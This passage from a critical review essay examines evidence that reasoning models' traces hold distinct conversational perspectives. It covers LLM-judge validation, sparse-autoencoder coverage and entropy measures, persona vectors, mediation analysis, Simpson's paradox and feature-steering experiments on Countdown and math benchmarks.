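The judge did well. Its counts of speakers and turns had rank correlations of 0.86 and 0.89 with the true numbers. To test whether it could tell who said what, Kim and colleagues paired its perspectives with the real speakers to get the best overall match. The judge attributed 82% of the text correctly in conversations with two speakers, 76% with three and 69% with four. Its accuracy was 73% when weighted to match the number of perspectives it had found in the models' traces.

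Kim and colleagues also used the debaters' biographies to check the judge's estimates of expertise. The diversity of expertise that the judge inferred from the text correlated moderately with the diversity of the biographies (rank correlation 0.55). They report no such check for the personality scores, so the study doesn't show whether the judge's "neuroticism" matches anything a psychologist would measure in a speaker.

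The more serious gap is that every conversation in the test had at least two speakers, so the test can't measure how often the judge finds several voices in one person's monologue. This is the error that matters most for reasoning traces. The rank correlation would also be the same if the judge added one imaginary speaker to every conversation.

A natural test would be to run the judge on think-aloud transcripts, which psychologists make by recording people who say whatever they are thinking while they solve a problem. They are full of hesitations, corrections and abandoned ideas, but each has only one speaker. Neither the paper nor its supplement reports running the judge on such transcripts, or on any other text known to come from one person. If the judge found about three perspectives in the average transcript, R1's traces would look like ordinary solitary thinking. If it nearly always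 found one, the 2.9 would be much stronger evidence of distinct perspectives.

The instruction-tuned traces are a partial substitute. The judge usually found a single perspective in them, so it doesn't find multiple perspectives in everything. But these traces are easy cases, because most are tidy explanations with few of the signs listed in the judge's instructions.

Debates are also easier to divide than traces. Debaters defend opposing positions, often refer to each other, and have a moderator who hands over from one to the next. Kim and colleagues evidently had debates in mind when they wrote the instructions for marking turns, which mention moderators' interjections and one-minute warnings. In the chemistry trace, by contrast, many turns are only one sentence long, and all the turns serve the same goal. The 73% may well be too high for text like this.

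### Coverage and entropy

Kim and colleagues also looked for variety in activations, using the features of a sparse autoencoder. A language model scored each of the 32,768 features from 0 to 100 for relevance to personality, and again for relevance to expertise, based on a short description of the feature. A threshold of 50 gave 5,455 personality-related features, such as expressions of frustration, and 15,436 expertise-related ones, such as programming terms. The expertise category is very broad, since it includes nearly half of all the features.

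For each category they calculated two measures. Coverage is the number of different features that are active at least once anywhere in the trace. Entropy describes how evenly the activity is spread over them:

H = −Σ a_f · log(a_f)

Here a_f is feature f's share of the activity in its category. (Kim and colleagues describe a_f as a number of tokens, but the formula only gives an entropy if a_f is a share.) A trace with four active features has a coverage of 4, however the activity is divided among them. Its entropy is 1.39 if each feature has a quarter of the activity, but only 0.17 if one has 97% and the others have 1% each.

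To compare R1 with other models, Kim and colleagues fed finished traces from R1, V3 and two Llama models into the smaller Llama, which has 8 billion parameters, and recorded which features became active. R1's traces produced higher coverage and entropy in both categories.

The paper presents this as agreement between the text and the activations, but the activations come from a small Llama model reading R1's text, not from R1. The comparison shows that R1's text varies in a way that is reflected in another language model's activations, which would presumably also be true of a chapter of a novel.

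Kim and colleagues show the comparison in a chart but don't mention adjusting for length, although coverage can only grow as a trace gets longer. They did record a reasoning model's own activations in a separate steering experiment on the small distilled model. Turning up a feature for exclamations like "Oh!" raised both measures in that experiment.

The feature labels are also questionable. Two features appear in both the supplement's list of personality-related features and its list of expertise-related features, with the same activity figures but unrelated descriptions. The personality list describes feature 26139 as "phrases related to social interaction and community engagement", while the expertise list describes it as "mathematical concepts related to integers and their properties". Feature 14476 is about emotional themes in stories in the personality list and quantities and their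 units in the expertise list. The traces behind these lists are solutions to arithmetic puzzles, so the mathematical descriptions are much more plausible, but the main text cites both features as examples of personality.

Even if every feature were labelled correctly, a wide variety of active features wouldn't establish distinct perspectives, because a single writer who is frustrated in one paragraph and confident in the next would activate features for both. For the perspectives to be distinct, each speaker would need its own recurring group of features, and Kim and colleagues don't report testing this.

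### Eight roles inside four models

Herrmann and colleagues come closer to such a test. They took the eight roles that they also used as paragraph labels, such as planner, explorer and verifier, and looked for each one in the activations of four models. For each role they made a persona vector, a direction found by comparing two sets of responses:

v = (mean activation when told to play the role) − (mean activation when told not to)

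The two prompts for the planner were "Respond like a strategic planner" and "Do not plan or outline". While a model worked on a question, the researchers measured at every step how far its activations pointed along each of the eight vectors. They call the resulting eight curves a polylogue, but say the term doesn't imply separate agents or voices in the model.

The questions came from MMLU-Pro. The table gives the main results. The model in the top row is instruction-tuned, and the other three are reasoning models.

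| Model | Effective rank of the eight vectors | Match with text labels: role frequency / persona vectors | Accuracy: unsteered / steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 3.74 | 0.59 / 0.35 | 63.3% / 64.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 2.83 | 0.50 / 0.51 | 62.3% / 64.5% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 2.68 | 0.49 / 0.54 | 53.0% / 38.5% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 1.85 | 0.51 / 0.47 | 44.4% / 48.8% |

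The effective rank estimates how many independent directions the eight vectors really amount to:

r = (Σ σᵢ²)² / Σ σᵢ⁴

The singular values σᵢ measure how strongly the set of vectors extends in each independent direction. The result would be 8 for eight equally long vectors at right angles to one another, and 1 for eight vectors along one line. The actual results range from 1.85 to 3.74, so the eight roles overlap a great deal.

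The solver, which does the calculations, and the verifier, which checks them, are one of the closest pairs, with a distance of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their vectors lie largely along the same line, but the measure ignores sign, so they may point in similar or nearly opposite directions. This overlap is awkward for a theory in which one voice works and another objects.

The instruction-tuned model has the highest effective rank, although one might expect reasoning training to make the roles more distinct. But the comparison between models is rough. Herrmann and colleagues note that they built all the vectors from the same prompt template, which can make them more alike. They also selected a different layer for each model, from layer 0 in the instruction-tuned model to layer 31 in Nemotron, and activations at such different depths may not be comparable.

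To see whether the vectors match the text, Herrmann and colleagues ranked the eight roles by their activation in each paragraph. A language model had assigned each paragraph a role from the text alone. The paragraph scores 1 if that role ranks first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on.

Random rankings average 0.34. A better baseline always ranks the roles by how common they are overall, ignoring the activations. The persona vectors beat this frequency baseline in only two of the four models, by 0.01 in the R1 distillation and 0.05 in Phi-4-reasoning. In the other two, the frequency baseline scored higher.

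The match may be better than it looks, because a paragraph can explore, calculate and check at once, and the labelling model had to choose one role for it. But the vectors may also not be specific enough. The explorer vector stayed active in the instruction-tuned model, whose text contains almost no exploring. Either that model explores alternatives without writing them down, or the vector picks up something other than exploration.

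Herrmann and colleagues also used the eight curves to predict whether an answer would be correct. The predictions were informative, but not clearly better than those from eight random directions. They conclude that the signal can't come from the meaning of the roles, because almost any small set of directions captures much of it.

In the R1 distillation, the strongest single predictor of whether an answer was correct was the "monitor" role, which tracks progress and confusion. High monitor activation at the last step was associated with wrong answers. This may partly reflect unfinished work, since the researchers limited sequences to 3,072 tokens, which cut off any longer trace before the model had finished.

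Herrmann and colleagues then steered each model using its five strongest links between a role, a paragraph position and correctness. They added the role's vector in that paragraph if the link was positive and subtracted it if the link was negative. On 504 questions, accuracy rose by 0.8, 2.2 and 4.4 percentage points in three models (about 4, 11 and 22 questions). In Phi-4-reasoning, it fell by 14.5 points (about 73 questions).

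The gains are too small to rely on. If the steered and unsteered runs were independent samples, the standard error of each difference would be about 3 points. Both runs used the same questions, so the true uncertainty may be smaller. But Herrmann and colleagues give no significance estimates, and they advise caution about the smaller gains.

The collapse of Phi-4-reasoning is far too large to be chance, but the steering may simply have pushed the model's activations hard enough to garble its output. The researchers had chosen the layer and strength of the steering in an earlier search with a mostly different set of personas, including creativity and agreeableness. The strength they used for Phi-4-reasoning was the highest they had tried.

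They also didn't compare the results with steering in random directions, although random directions had predicted correctness about as well as the roles. Some of the gains could come from stopping earlier. In one of their examples, steering towards the "arbiter", the role that commits to an answer, made the model settle on a solution and end its reasoning. Under a length limit, stopping earlier could by itself turn some unfinished traces into correct answers.

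The experiment measured only the final answers, so it can't show whether weakening the verifier's vector reduces only the checking in a trace.

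## Does the link between debate and accuracy show cause?

Reasoning models write more conversational traces than instruction-tuned models, and they get more answers right. Kim and colleagues used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the difference in accuracy is explained by the difference in conversation. This statistical method divides an effect into a part that runs through intermediate variables and a part that doesn't.

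Suppose a school wants to know why tutored pupils do better in an exam. The tutored pupils do two more hours of homework a week than the others, and among pupils with the same amount of tutoring, each extra hour of homework goes with three more marks. Mediation analysis multiplies the two numbers and attributes six of the tutored pupils' extra marks to homework. But the homework may not have caused those marks, because keen pupils may both do more homework and pay more attention in class.

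### From model type to accuracy

In the study, the type of model takes the place of tutoring and accuracy takes the place of exam marks. Two sets of behaviours lie in between: eight social behaviours (the four conversational behaviours and the four groups of Bales's roles) and the four cognitive behaviours. The equations are:

Sₖ = λₖ · R + error

C_c = φ_c · R + Σ ψ_ck · Sₖ + error

Y = β · R + Σ δₖ · Sₖ + Σ θ_c · C_c + γ · log(length) + error

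R is 1 if R1 or QwQ-32B produced the trace and 0 if an instruction-tuned model did. Sₖ and C_c count the social and cognitive behaviours in the trace, and Y is 1 if the answer is right. λₖ is how many more times social behaviour k appears in a reasoning model's trace than in an instruction-tuned model's, and δₖ is the change in the probability of a right answer associated with one more occurrence. The equations include a constant for each problem, so they compare traces on the same problem. Kim and colleagues left out the instruction-following test because its answers are difficult to score, which left 7,738 problems.

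Multiplying the coefficients along each route from R to Y gives four paths:

| Path from model type to accuracy | Formula | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Through social behaviours | Σ λₖδₖ | 0.07 |
| Through social, then cognitive behaviours | ΣΣ λₖψ_ckθ_c | 0.01 |
| Through cognitive behaviours only | Σ φ_cθ_c | 0.00 |
| Direct (everything else) | β | 0.253 |

The paths add up to about 0.33. The two that begin with social behaviours account for 0.08 of this, or 24%, which is consistent with the claim that social behaviours explain "more than 20%" of accuracy. The supplement's prose lists a direct path of 0.06 and a total of 0.26, but 0.06, 0.07 and 0.01 add up to only 0.14, which would make the social share 57%. The direct path is therefore probably 0.253, as in the full table of estimates.

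On that reading, about three-quarters of the sum is unrelated to any behaviour the judge counted. The abstract makes a much stronger claim, that social behaviours "together account for the accuracy advantage".

The 24% isn't a share of the actual gap in accuracy either, because the sum behind it leaves out the path through trace length. Longer traces were less accurate (γ = −0.134), and reasoning models write much longer ones. If their traces were five times as long, for example, that path would add −0.134 × ln 5, or about −0.22, and the actual gap would be about 0.11, not 0.33.

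### Agreement makes up most of the social path

The full estimates make it possible to work out what each social behaviour contributes. The last column multiplies the two before it.

| Behaviour | Extra occurrences per trace (λ) | Accuracy per occurrence, in points (δ) | Contribution, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 4.0 | +0.9 | +3.6 |
| Perspective shift | 3.3 | −0.6 | −2.0 |
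| Conflict of perspectives | 2.8 | −0.6 | −1.7 |
| Reconciliation | 1.7 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Asking | 3.3 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| Giving | 46.8 | just below 0 | 0 to −2.3 |
| Positive roles | 4.0 | +2.0 | +8.0 |
| Negative roles | 9.2 | −0.1 | −0.9 |

The four conversational behaviours almost cancel out. Positive roles contribute 8 points, which is more than the whole social path.

About nine-tenths of the positive roles in the reasoning models' traces are agreement, which a model is likely to express when a calculation comes out right. The successful Countdown trace described earlier ends with "Yes, that's it!" and "Perfect!", which the model wrote after it had found the solution. When such remarks follow success, the correlation between them is not evidence that agreeing helps.

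Conflict has a negative coefficient, but this doesn't show that conflict does harm. Backtracking also has a negative coefficient (−0.003), even though going back from a dead end is usually sensible. A model backtracks when something has gone wrong, and conflict, such as "Wait, that can't be right", tends to appear in the same circumstances.

### What a causal reading has to assume

δₖ measures the effect of a behaviour only if traces with more of that behaviour are otherwise comparable to traces with less. Most importantly, reasoning training must not produce something else that causes both the behaviour and correct answers.

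It is hard to conclude from this link that debate makes models more accurate, because reinforcement learning can change many habits at once. A model may learn to test more candidate solutions, calculate more carefully and give up less easily. Suppose each candidate it tests raises its accuracy by two points, and it comments on each test. A regression that includes the comments but not the tests will attribute the two points to the comments.

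R1's training is an even more obvious common cause of debate and accuracy, since it combined conversational examples with rewards for right answers. If the annotators who rewrote those examples had preferred a textbook style, R1 might have become just as accurate with far fewer conversational remarks.

The analysis does control for some habits by counting the four cognitive behaviours. But all the paths through these counts add up to only about one point of accuracy. Either the habits matter much less than most researchers think, or the counts measure them poorly, in which case controlling for them doesn't remove much of the confounding.

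The equations also assume that conflict can lead to backtracking but not the reverse. A model might equally well return to an earlier step and then write an objection to it. The labels overlap too, so in some cases the judge counted a single sentence as both behaviours.

### How a correlation can reverse

Comparing different models can give the opposite result from comparing one model's traces with each other. In this invented example, two models write 2,000 traces each:

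| | Right answers with conflict | Right answers without conflict | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 864 of 1,200 (72%) | 736 of 800 (92%) | 80% |
| Model B | 31 of 100 (31%) | 969 of 1,900 (51%) | 50% |
| Both together | 895 of 1,300 (69%) | 1,705 of 2,700 (63%) | 65% |

Traces with conflict are more accurate than the others in the pooled data, but 20 points less accurate within each model. This reversal, called Simpson's paradox, occurs because model A, the more accurate model, wrote 92% of the traces with conflict and only 30% of the others.

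Mediation analysis would not make this particular mistake, because its equation for accuracy includes the type of model. Here it would find that conflict goes with a loss of 20 points. Model A shows conflict 55 percentage points more often, so the path through conflict would be 0.55 × −20, or −11 points, and the direct path would be +41. Together they make the 30-point gap between the models. (As shares of the gap, they would be −37% and 137%, which illustrates why such shares are hard to interpret when some paths are negative.)

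But Kim and colleagues sorted six models into only two types, and a similar problem can arise within a type. Each model wrote one trace per problem, so comparing traces on the same problem always means comparing different models. The Llama model with 8 billion parameters averages 2.3 conflicts per trace, and the one with 70 billion averages 1.1. If the smaller model also makes more mistakes, as one would expect, that difference between the models lowers the coefficient for conflict, even if conflict doesn't affect either model's accuracy. The negative coefficients in the mediation analysis therefore don't show how conflict affects accuracy within any one model.

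### Right and wrong traces from the same models

Comparing right and wrong answers from the same model rules out differences in training as an explanation. Most studies that do this find that signs of doubt and reconsideration are more common in the wrong answers.

*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) reanalysed public traces from six reasoning models, including R1 and QwQ-32B. On H-ARC, a set of visual puzzles about transforming grids, wrong traces contained 0.43 more hedging expressions (such as "wait", "actually" and "hmm") per 1,000 characters than correct ones, or about nine more in a trace of 20,000 characters. The estimate controls for trace length, puzzle and model, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0007). On a set of relational reasoning problems, wrong traces differed mainly in repetition. Their share of repeated five-word sequences was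 7.4 percentage points higher, though each model made only five to eight errors on these problems.

In *Know When to Stop*, Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied one small model, Nemotron-4B. They had it attempt each of 30 AIME problems 32 times and sorted the 960 traces into five groups by length. Within these groups, wrong traces contained more phrases that signal a contradiction, such as "can't be right" and "which is impossible", than correct ones. The difference was moderate, and the phrases were rare, at fewer than one per 2,000 words.

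A much larger difference was in recomputation, where the model calculates the same number repeatedly. In the shortest group, wrong traces had 14.6 recomputations per 100 words and right ones had 4.9. Hedging was about equally common in both, at roughly 0.5 expressions per 100 words. This differs from Wang's result, perhaps because the two studies use different models and tasks or control for different things. In Nemotron, wrong answers seem to be associated more with repeated calculation than with debate.

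*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* is the largest of these studies, with more than a million traces. The study trained three small models with reinforcement learning on mathematics, and also trained the smallest on cryptic crosswords and sliding-block puzzles. It saved copies of the models at regular intervals, and each copy attempted every test problem eight times at each randomness setting. An LLM judge then looked for places in the traces where a model switched strategies.

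Such changes of strategy appeared in about 6.3% of traces, and those traces were usually less accurate than the rest. Changing strategy wasn't reliably linked to higher accuracy later in training, or when the model was uncertain about its next words. The study also applied a strict test for an "Aha!" moment on a given problem, and almost nothing passed. The test requires that all earlier copies of the model mostly failed on the problem and rarely changed strategy, and that the current copy does better when it changes strategy than on average.

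However, the models were weak. The smallest, which produced most of the traces, scored 35% on the mathematics test and 10% on the crosswords, and it solved almost none of the sliding-block puzzles. A model that rarely finds a good strategy has little to gain from switching. The judge was also cautious and counted a change of strategy only if the trace contained certain cue words and the judge was confident. The results may not carry over to a model like R1.

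One result from the same study is a reason not to treat these correlations as effects. When the researchers showed a model its first attempt, added a sentence beginning "Wait, we need to reconsider", and had it try again, accuracy on the mathematics test rose by 8.4 percentage points in cases of high uncertainty. Prompted reconsidering was therefore associated with improvement, even though spontaneous reconsidering was associated with error. Some of the gain may come from having a second attempt rather than from the added sentence.

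### Objections that help and objections that don't

Simple counts of self-questioning remarks combine ones with very different consequences. On one AIME problem, Nemotron reached the correct answer, 279, and then wrote "Is that the answer? Wait, let me verify". It kept checking until it ran out of space and never gave a final answer. On a geometry problem, a version of Nemotron with further training got impossible distances and wrote "That can't be". It traced them to an error about how two circles touch, corrected it, and solved the problem.

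Lee, Dai and colleagues trained that second version with a method that rewards the stretches of a trace that lead to a correct intermediate answer and penalises those that lead away from one. On AIME 2024, it wrote more contradiction phrases than a version with ordinary training (0.89 per trace against 0.72) and was more accurate (65.3% against 62.2%). This resembles the invented example, because contradictions in the original Nemotron's traces on the same problems were associated with wrong answers. But the pattern didn't hold on AIME 2025, where the new version again wrote more contradiction phrases (0.72 against 0.54) but was less accurate (47.5% against 50.3%). So when two versions of a model are compared, the one that contradicts itself more can be either more or less accurate.

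### Could hard problems explain both?

Debate may still help accuracy, despite the evidence from wrong traces. Hard problems provoke both more debate and more errors, so the two will occur together even if debate is harmless or useful, just as patients who see many doctors tend to be in worse health.

This reply is strong because difficulty alone could produce Model A's whole 20-point deficit in the invented example. Suppose that half of the model's problems are easy and it gets them all right, while it gets 60% of the hard ones right. Suppose also that conflict has no effect on accuracy but appears in 36% of traces on easy problems and 84% on hard ones. Its traces with conflict will then be right 72% of the time and those without it 92%, as in the table.

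R1's traces contain more conflict on harder problems, which gives the reply some support. Testing it requires comparing attempts at the same problem, which the studies do to different degrees.

Each length group in the Nemotron comparison mixes traces from all 30 problems, so the correct traces in a group may come mainly from the easier problems. Lee, Dai and colleagues had 32 attempts at every problem and could have compared correct and incorrect attempts at the same one, but they report the results only by length.

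Wang's estimate for hedging is better because it removes the average for each puzzle and each model. But each model contributes only one attempt per puzzle, and the method treats a puzzle as equally hard for all models. If a puzzle suits R1 but not QwQ-32B, QwQ-32B may hedge more and fail on it, and the adjustment won't remove the resulting link between hedging and failure.

Wang also found that models write longer traces on puzzles that take people longer, so trace length partly follows difficulty. But on the same puzzle, the models' failed traces were longer than their successful ones, while people who succeeded had generally worked longer than people who failed. At least some of the extra text in failed traces therefore seems to reflect how the attempt went, not just the puzzle itself.

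*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* comes closest to the design needed, because it has the same copy of a model attempt each problem eight times. But if 6.3% of traces contain a change of strategy, there is on average only about one such trace for every two problems. Most problems would then have no trace with a change to compare with the others, so any estimate has to combine many problems.

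*First Try Matters* (2025) compared the first candidate answer with the final one within individual traces from eight reasoning models. Because the model and problem are the same for both answers, difficulty can't explain a difference between them. The study found that accuracy depends mainly on the first candidate and that the reflection after it adds little. However, a model may also question itself before reaching its first answer, and this comparison can't measure the effect of that earlier questioning.

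In the same study, models took longer to reach a first answer on hard AIME problems than on the easier MATH-500 problems, and reflected less afterwards. If reflection after an answer is more common on easy problems, difficulty should make it look more helpful than it is. So difficulty can bias the correlation in either direction, depending on which behaviour researchers count and where in the trace it occurs.

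Comparing many attempts by one model at the same problem would still not establish that debate affects accuracy. An attempt that begins with a misreading is likely to contain more objections, and is also more likely to fail, than one that begins well. Controlling for the problem can't remove this difference, because it arises between attempts at the same problem. To separate the effect of an objection from the effect of the trouble that prompted it, researchers have to add or remove the objection themselves.

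## What happens when a conversational feature is turned up or down?

In a steering experiment, researchers make the reasoning trace more conversational themselves, so the puzzle's difficulty can't explain the added conversation. Kim and colleagues steered DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B toward a feature that tends to be active on exclamations like "Oh!", and its accuracy on Countdown puzzles doubled from 27.1% to 54.8%. This is better evidence of cause than any correlation, but it shows only that the steering raised accuracy. The steering changed many things about the traces at once, and only some of them have to do with conversation, so the gain may not have come from the conversation itself.

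### How the researchers chose the feature

Kim and colleagues applied an autoencoder with 32,768 features to layer 15, near the middle of the model. The autoencoder was trained on SlimPajama, a large, general text collection that includes conversations but isn't about reasoning.

For each feature, Kim and colleagues took about 50 passages in which it was strongly active. A language model scored each passage from 0 ("clearly a single-person thought") to 100 ("clearly a conversation or a response to someone"). This gave every feature a conversation ratio, the share of its activations that occur in conversational settings. They kept features with a ratio above 50% that were mostly active within the first four tokens of a sentence. From these they picked feature 30939, which Gemini-2.5-Pro summarised as "a discourse marker for surprise, realization, or acknowledgment".

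The feature's conversation ratio is 65.7%, which puts it in the top 1% of features. It was chosen because researchers who study human conversation treat surprise as a sign that someone is moving between contrasting perspectives. But about a third of the feature's activations occur outside conversation, and people also say "Oh!" when they spot their own mistakes, so "surprise" would describe the feature about as well as "conversational surprise".

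Kim and colleagues don't say how many features passed both filters, or whether they tried steering with any of the others before choosing this one.

### Adding surprise to every token

The researchers applied the steering formula given earlier, h′ = h + s · d, at layer 15, with the direction of feature 30939 as d. This adds the same vector at every token, whether or not anything surprising has happened. In SlimPajama, by contrast, the feature is active on only 0.016% of tokens, or about one in 6,250. Steering at +10 is therefore closer to setting a tone for the whole trace than to adding an objection at the right moment.

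Steering at −10 does more than turn the feature down. An autoencoder feature is either inactive or active to some positive degree. If this one is nearly always inactive in traces too, just switching it off would change very little. A strength of −10 pushes the activations past zero, to values the feature would never produce by itself.

Kim and colleagues tried seven strengths, from −15 to +15 in steps of five, and dropped the two extremes because accuracy fell there. They ran 1,024 puzzles at each strength. They used a language model to mark an answer correct if its final number matched the target. A short program could have checked this exactly, along with the rule about using each number once.

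The table compares steered traces with unsteered ones. The changes in the four conversational behaviours are adjusted for trace length, but those in the four cognitive behaviours are not.

| | Change at −10 | Change at +10 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (27.1% unsteered) | −3.3 points | +27.7 points |
| Question and answer | −0.83 per trace | +2.20 per trace |
| Perspective shift | −0.97 | +1.16 |
| Conflict of perspectives | −1.35 | +1.06 |
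| Reconciliation | −0.05 | +0.42 |
| Verification | −2.30 | +5.82 |
| Backtracking | −1.14 | +0.88 |
| Subgoal setting | −0.17 | +0.62 |
| Backward chaining | −0.35 | +0.81 |

At +10, the model solves about 284 more puzzles, which can't be chance. At −10, it solves about 34 fewer. That loss may be chance, because the standard error of the difference would be about 1.9 percentage points if the two runs were independent samples.

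The push made the traces more conversational and raised accuracy, but it is harder to establish whether the more conversational traces caused the gain in accuracy.

### More surprise, or more attempts?

The largest change in the table is in verification, which rose by almost six instances per trace. In Countdown, the judge counts a verification whenever the model compares a result with the target, as in "This equals 164, not 14". Models usually do this after trying a combination, so six more verifications probably mean several more combinations tried. A model that tries more combinations will solve more puzzles, whether or not its reasoning resembles a conversation.

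Trying more combinations takes more text. Kim and colleagues print an unsteered trace of a little over 100 words and a +10 trace for the same puzzle that runs to roughly 700, even with a long stretch in the middle left out. They control for length when counting conversational behaviours, but they report no comparison of accuracy at equal length.

Length could matter a great deal. If the unsteered model had a 27.1% chance of solving a puzzle on each independent attempt, it would solve 1 − 0.729² = 47% of puzzles within two attempts and 1 − 0.729³ = 61% within three, and the second figure is higher than the steered model's 54.8%. Real attempts aren't independent, because the model is likely to fail again on a puzzle it has failed once, so the true figures would be lower. But the steered model seems to have had room for far more than three attempts.

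Half a dozen extra random guesses would rarely hit the target, though. There are 7,680 ways to write an expression that uses four numbers once each (24 orders, 64 choices of operations and 5 ways to place the brackets), although many are equivalent. The steered model must have been choosing sensible combinations, and the objections may have helped it choose. The experiment can't separate that benefit from the benefit of continuing for longer.

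Kim and colleagues estimated how much of the accuracy gain came through the four cognitive behaviours, with the same kind of path model they used to compare reasoning and instruction-tuned models. The indirect path, through these behaviours, accounted for 6.6 percentage points of accuracy, and the direct path for 22.8. They interpret the direct path as a sign that conversational features help the model explore possible solutions.

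However, "direct" only means that the effect doesn't run through the four counted habits, so it could still run through trace length or a general change of style. More importantly, the model contains no path through question and answer, perspective shifts, conflict or reconciliation, so the 0.228 is not an estimate of what conversation contributes.

The feature-diversity results have a similar problem. With length held constant, traces at +10 activated about 316 more personality-related features and 391 more expertise-related ones than unsteered traces, and the activity was spread more evenly. Kim and colleagues interpret this as a sign of more diverse perspectives. But among the features they list as more active, the one with the biggest increase is described as "numeric values and their mathematical operations". Its activation ratio rose from 0.218 to 0.386, as one would expect if the traces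 contained more arithmetic.

Kim and colleagues also took these measurements at layer 15, the same layer where they added the direction. Features overlap, so adding one feature's direction can activate other features without any change in the text. The researchers don't make clear whether the added direction was still present when they measured.

### Did steering restore the model's usual style?

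The flat, unsteered Countdown trace shown earlier is odd for a reasoning model, which even put its final answer inside the working.

This model doesn't normally write like that. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) asked the same model to convert the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates, a task that takes a student a few seconds. Without steering, the model began "Okay, so I have this problem where I need to" and went on for about 1,500 tokens. The +10 Countdown trace opens with the same words.

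So something about the Countdown set-up, perhaps the prompt, may have suppressed the model's ordinary reasoning, and the steering may have restored it rather than added a debate to it. The low starting accuracy fits this explanation. In Galichin and colleagues' tests, the unsteered model got 93.2% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and 53.3% on AIME 2024, both by majority vote over four answers. It would be surprising if the same model, reasoning normally, could solve only 27% of puzzles that involve adding and multiplying a few numbers.

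Some unsteered traces must have contained more verification and backtracking than the printed one. Steering at −10 removed an average of 2.3 verifications and 1.1 backtracks per trace, so the average unsteered trace must have had at least that many. The unsteered traces were probably a mixture of short ones with little verification or backtracking and long ones with more of both.

A change in the mix of long and short traces could produce similar gains, as an invented example shows. Suppose long traces solve 60% of puzzles and short ones 15%. If 27% of the traces are long, overall accuracy is about 27%. If steering raises the share of long traces to 88%, accuracy rises to about 55%. These figures almost exactly match the observed results, even though steering in this example only makes long traces more common and doesn't improve the reasoning in either kind. Publishing the distribution of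 trace lengths at each steering strength would make this explanation much easier to test.

If the explanation is right, steering should help much less where the model already writes in its usual style. Galichin and colleagues came close to testing this. Using a different autoencoder with 65,536 features on layer 19, they looked for features active near any of ten words typical of reasoning traces. They examined 200 candidates by hand and judged that 46 reflected uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They then steered with each of the 46 at twice its maximum activation.

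On MATH-500, only nine of the 46 features raised accuracy by half a point or more. Another 29 made little difference or lowered it slightly, and eight lowered it by up to four points. Galichin and colleagues tested the best nine, plus one that shortened traces, on two more benchmarks. The table gives some of the results, with the average trace length in thousands of tokens.

| | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
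|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 53.3% (12.4) | 93.2% (3.9) | 50.0% (7.9) |
| Feature 16778, longest traces | 56.7% (14.1) | 94.0% (4.7) | 51.0% (9.0) |
| Feature 61104, uncertainty | 66.7% (12.0) | 95.0% (3.6) | 53.0% (7.5) |
| Feature 3942, shortest traces | 56.7% (11.1) | 93.0% (3.4) | 46.5% (6.7) |

None of the features in their published results came close to doubling accuracy. There was little room to improve on MATH-500, but on GPQA Diamond, where half the answers were wrong, the best features gained only four points. Such small gains would be expected if most of the Countdown gain came from restoring a missing style, but they don't prove it, because the tasks, layer and features all differ between the experiments.

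The same table counts against the idea that longer traces explain all the accuracy gains. Feature 61104 raised accuracy on all three benchmarks while making the traces slightly shorter, and feature 16778 lengthened them the most but raised accuracy much less. The evidence is thin, since AIME 2024 has only 30 problems and the rise to 66.7% amounts to four more correct answers. The MATH-500 gains are also somewhat inflated, because Galichin and colleagues chose the features for their results on that benchmark. Still, an uncertainty feature seems able to improve accuracy a little without adding text. Galichin and colleagues describe this feature without reference to conversation, and their results don't require a conversational explanation.

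### How far a general style can go

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, estimated the effect of a reasoning model's general style separately from the effects of its particular habits. They steered base models, which have had no reasoning training. The base model wrote the text, and a reasoning model run alongside it determined which kind of step should come next. The researchers then added a direction they had trained to produce that kind of step. They also added a general "bias vector", which they trained on randomly chosen reasoning traces to capture what the traces have in common, such as the use of the first person.

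In the most successful pairing, Qwen2.5-32B followed by QwQ-32B, accuracy on MATH-500 went from 63.4% to 84.4%. QwQ-32B itself scored 86.4%, so steering closed 91% of the gap. Venhoff and colleagues then removed parts of the method:

| Steering of Qwen2.5-32B on MATH-500 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 63.4% |
| General style vector only | 76.8% |
| Style vector plus random directions | 77.2% |
| Style vector plus the right directions at random times | 77.8% |
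| Full method | 84.4% |

The general style vector alone produced 13.4 of the 21 points gained. The other 7 or so depended on adding the right direction at the right time. Kim and colleagues' steering is more like the style vector than the full method, because it applies one direction to every token. Their result could therefore be large even if the moments of surprise themselves did little.

Venhoff and colleagues had much less success with Llama-3.1-8B, the base model from which DeepSeek made its distilled version. Steering raised its MATH-500 score only from 27.8% to 29.6%, while the distilled version scored 79.8%. On easier school problems, steering closed 56% of the gap between the two models. So steering hardly brings out competition-level reasoning in this small model before it has had reasoning training. The distilled version has had that training, so steering can draw on reasoning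 it has already learned.

The reasoning model also helped steer the base models in this experiment. At each step, it compared different steering strengths and selected the one whose next word it assigned the highest probability, so the result may partly reflect the reasoning model's own ability.

A defender of the society of thought could accept all this and still fairly argue that steering switches on the conversation, because the style it restores is full of questions and objections. But that style also includes persistence, frequent checking and a willingness to start again. DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B learned all of these together by imitating R1, whose traces DeepSeek had partly trained to sound conversational. Steering the model towards "Oh!" could therefore bring out the other habits too, and those habits could be responsible for all of the improvement in accuracy.

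### Why turning the feature down matters

If conversation were producing the model's correct answers, removing it should lower accuracy substantially. At −10, the average trace lost 1.35 conflicts, more than it gained at +10, but accuracy fell by only 3.3 points. As a crude comparison, accuracy fell by 2.4 points for each conflict removed and rose by 26 points for each conflict added. Backtracking shows the same pattern, which fits that explanation poorly. Question-and-answer sequences and verification fit it better, since both rose at +10 by more than twice as much as they fell at −10.

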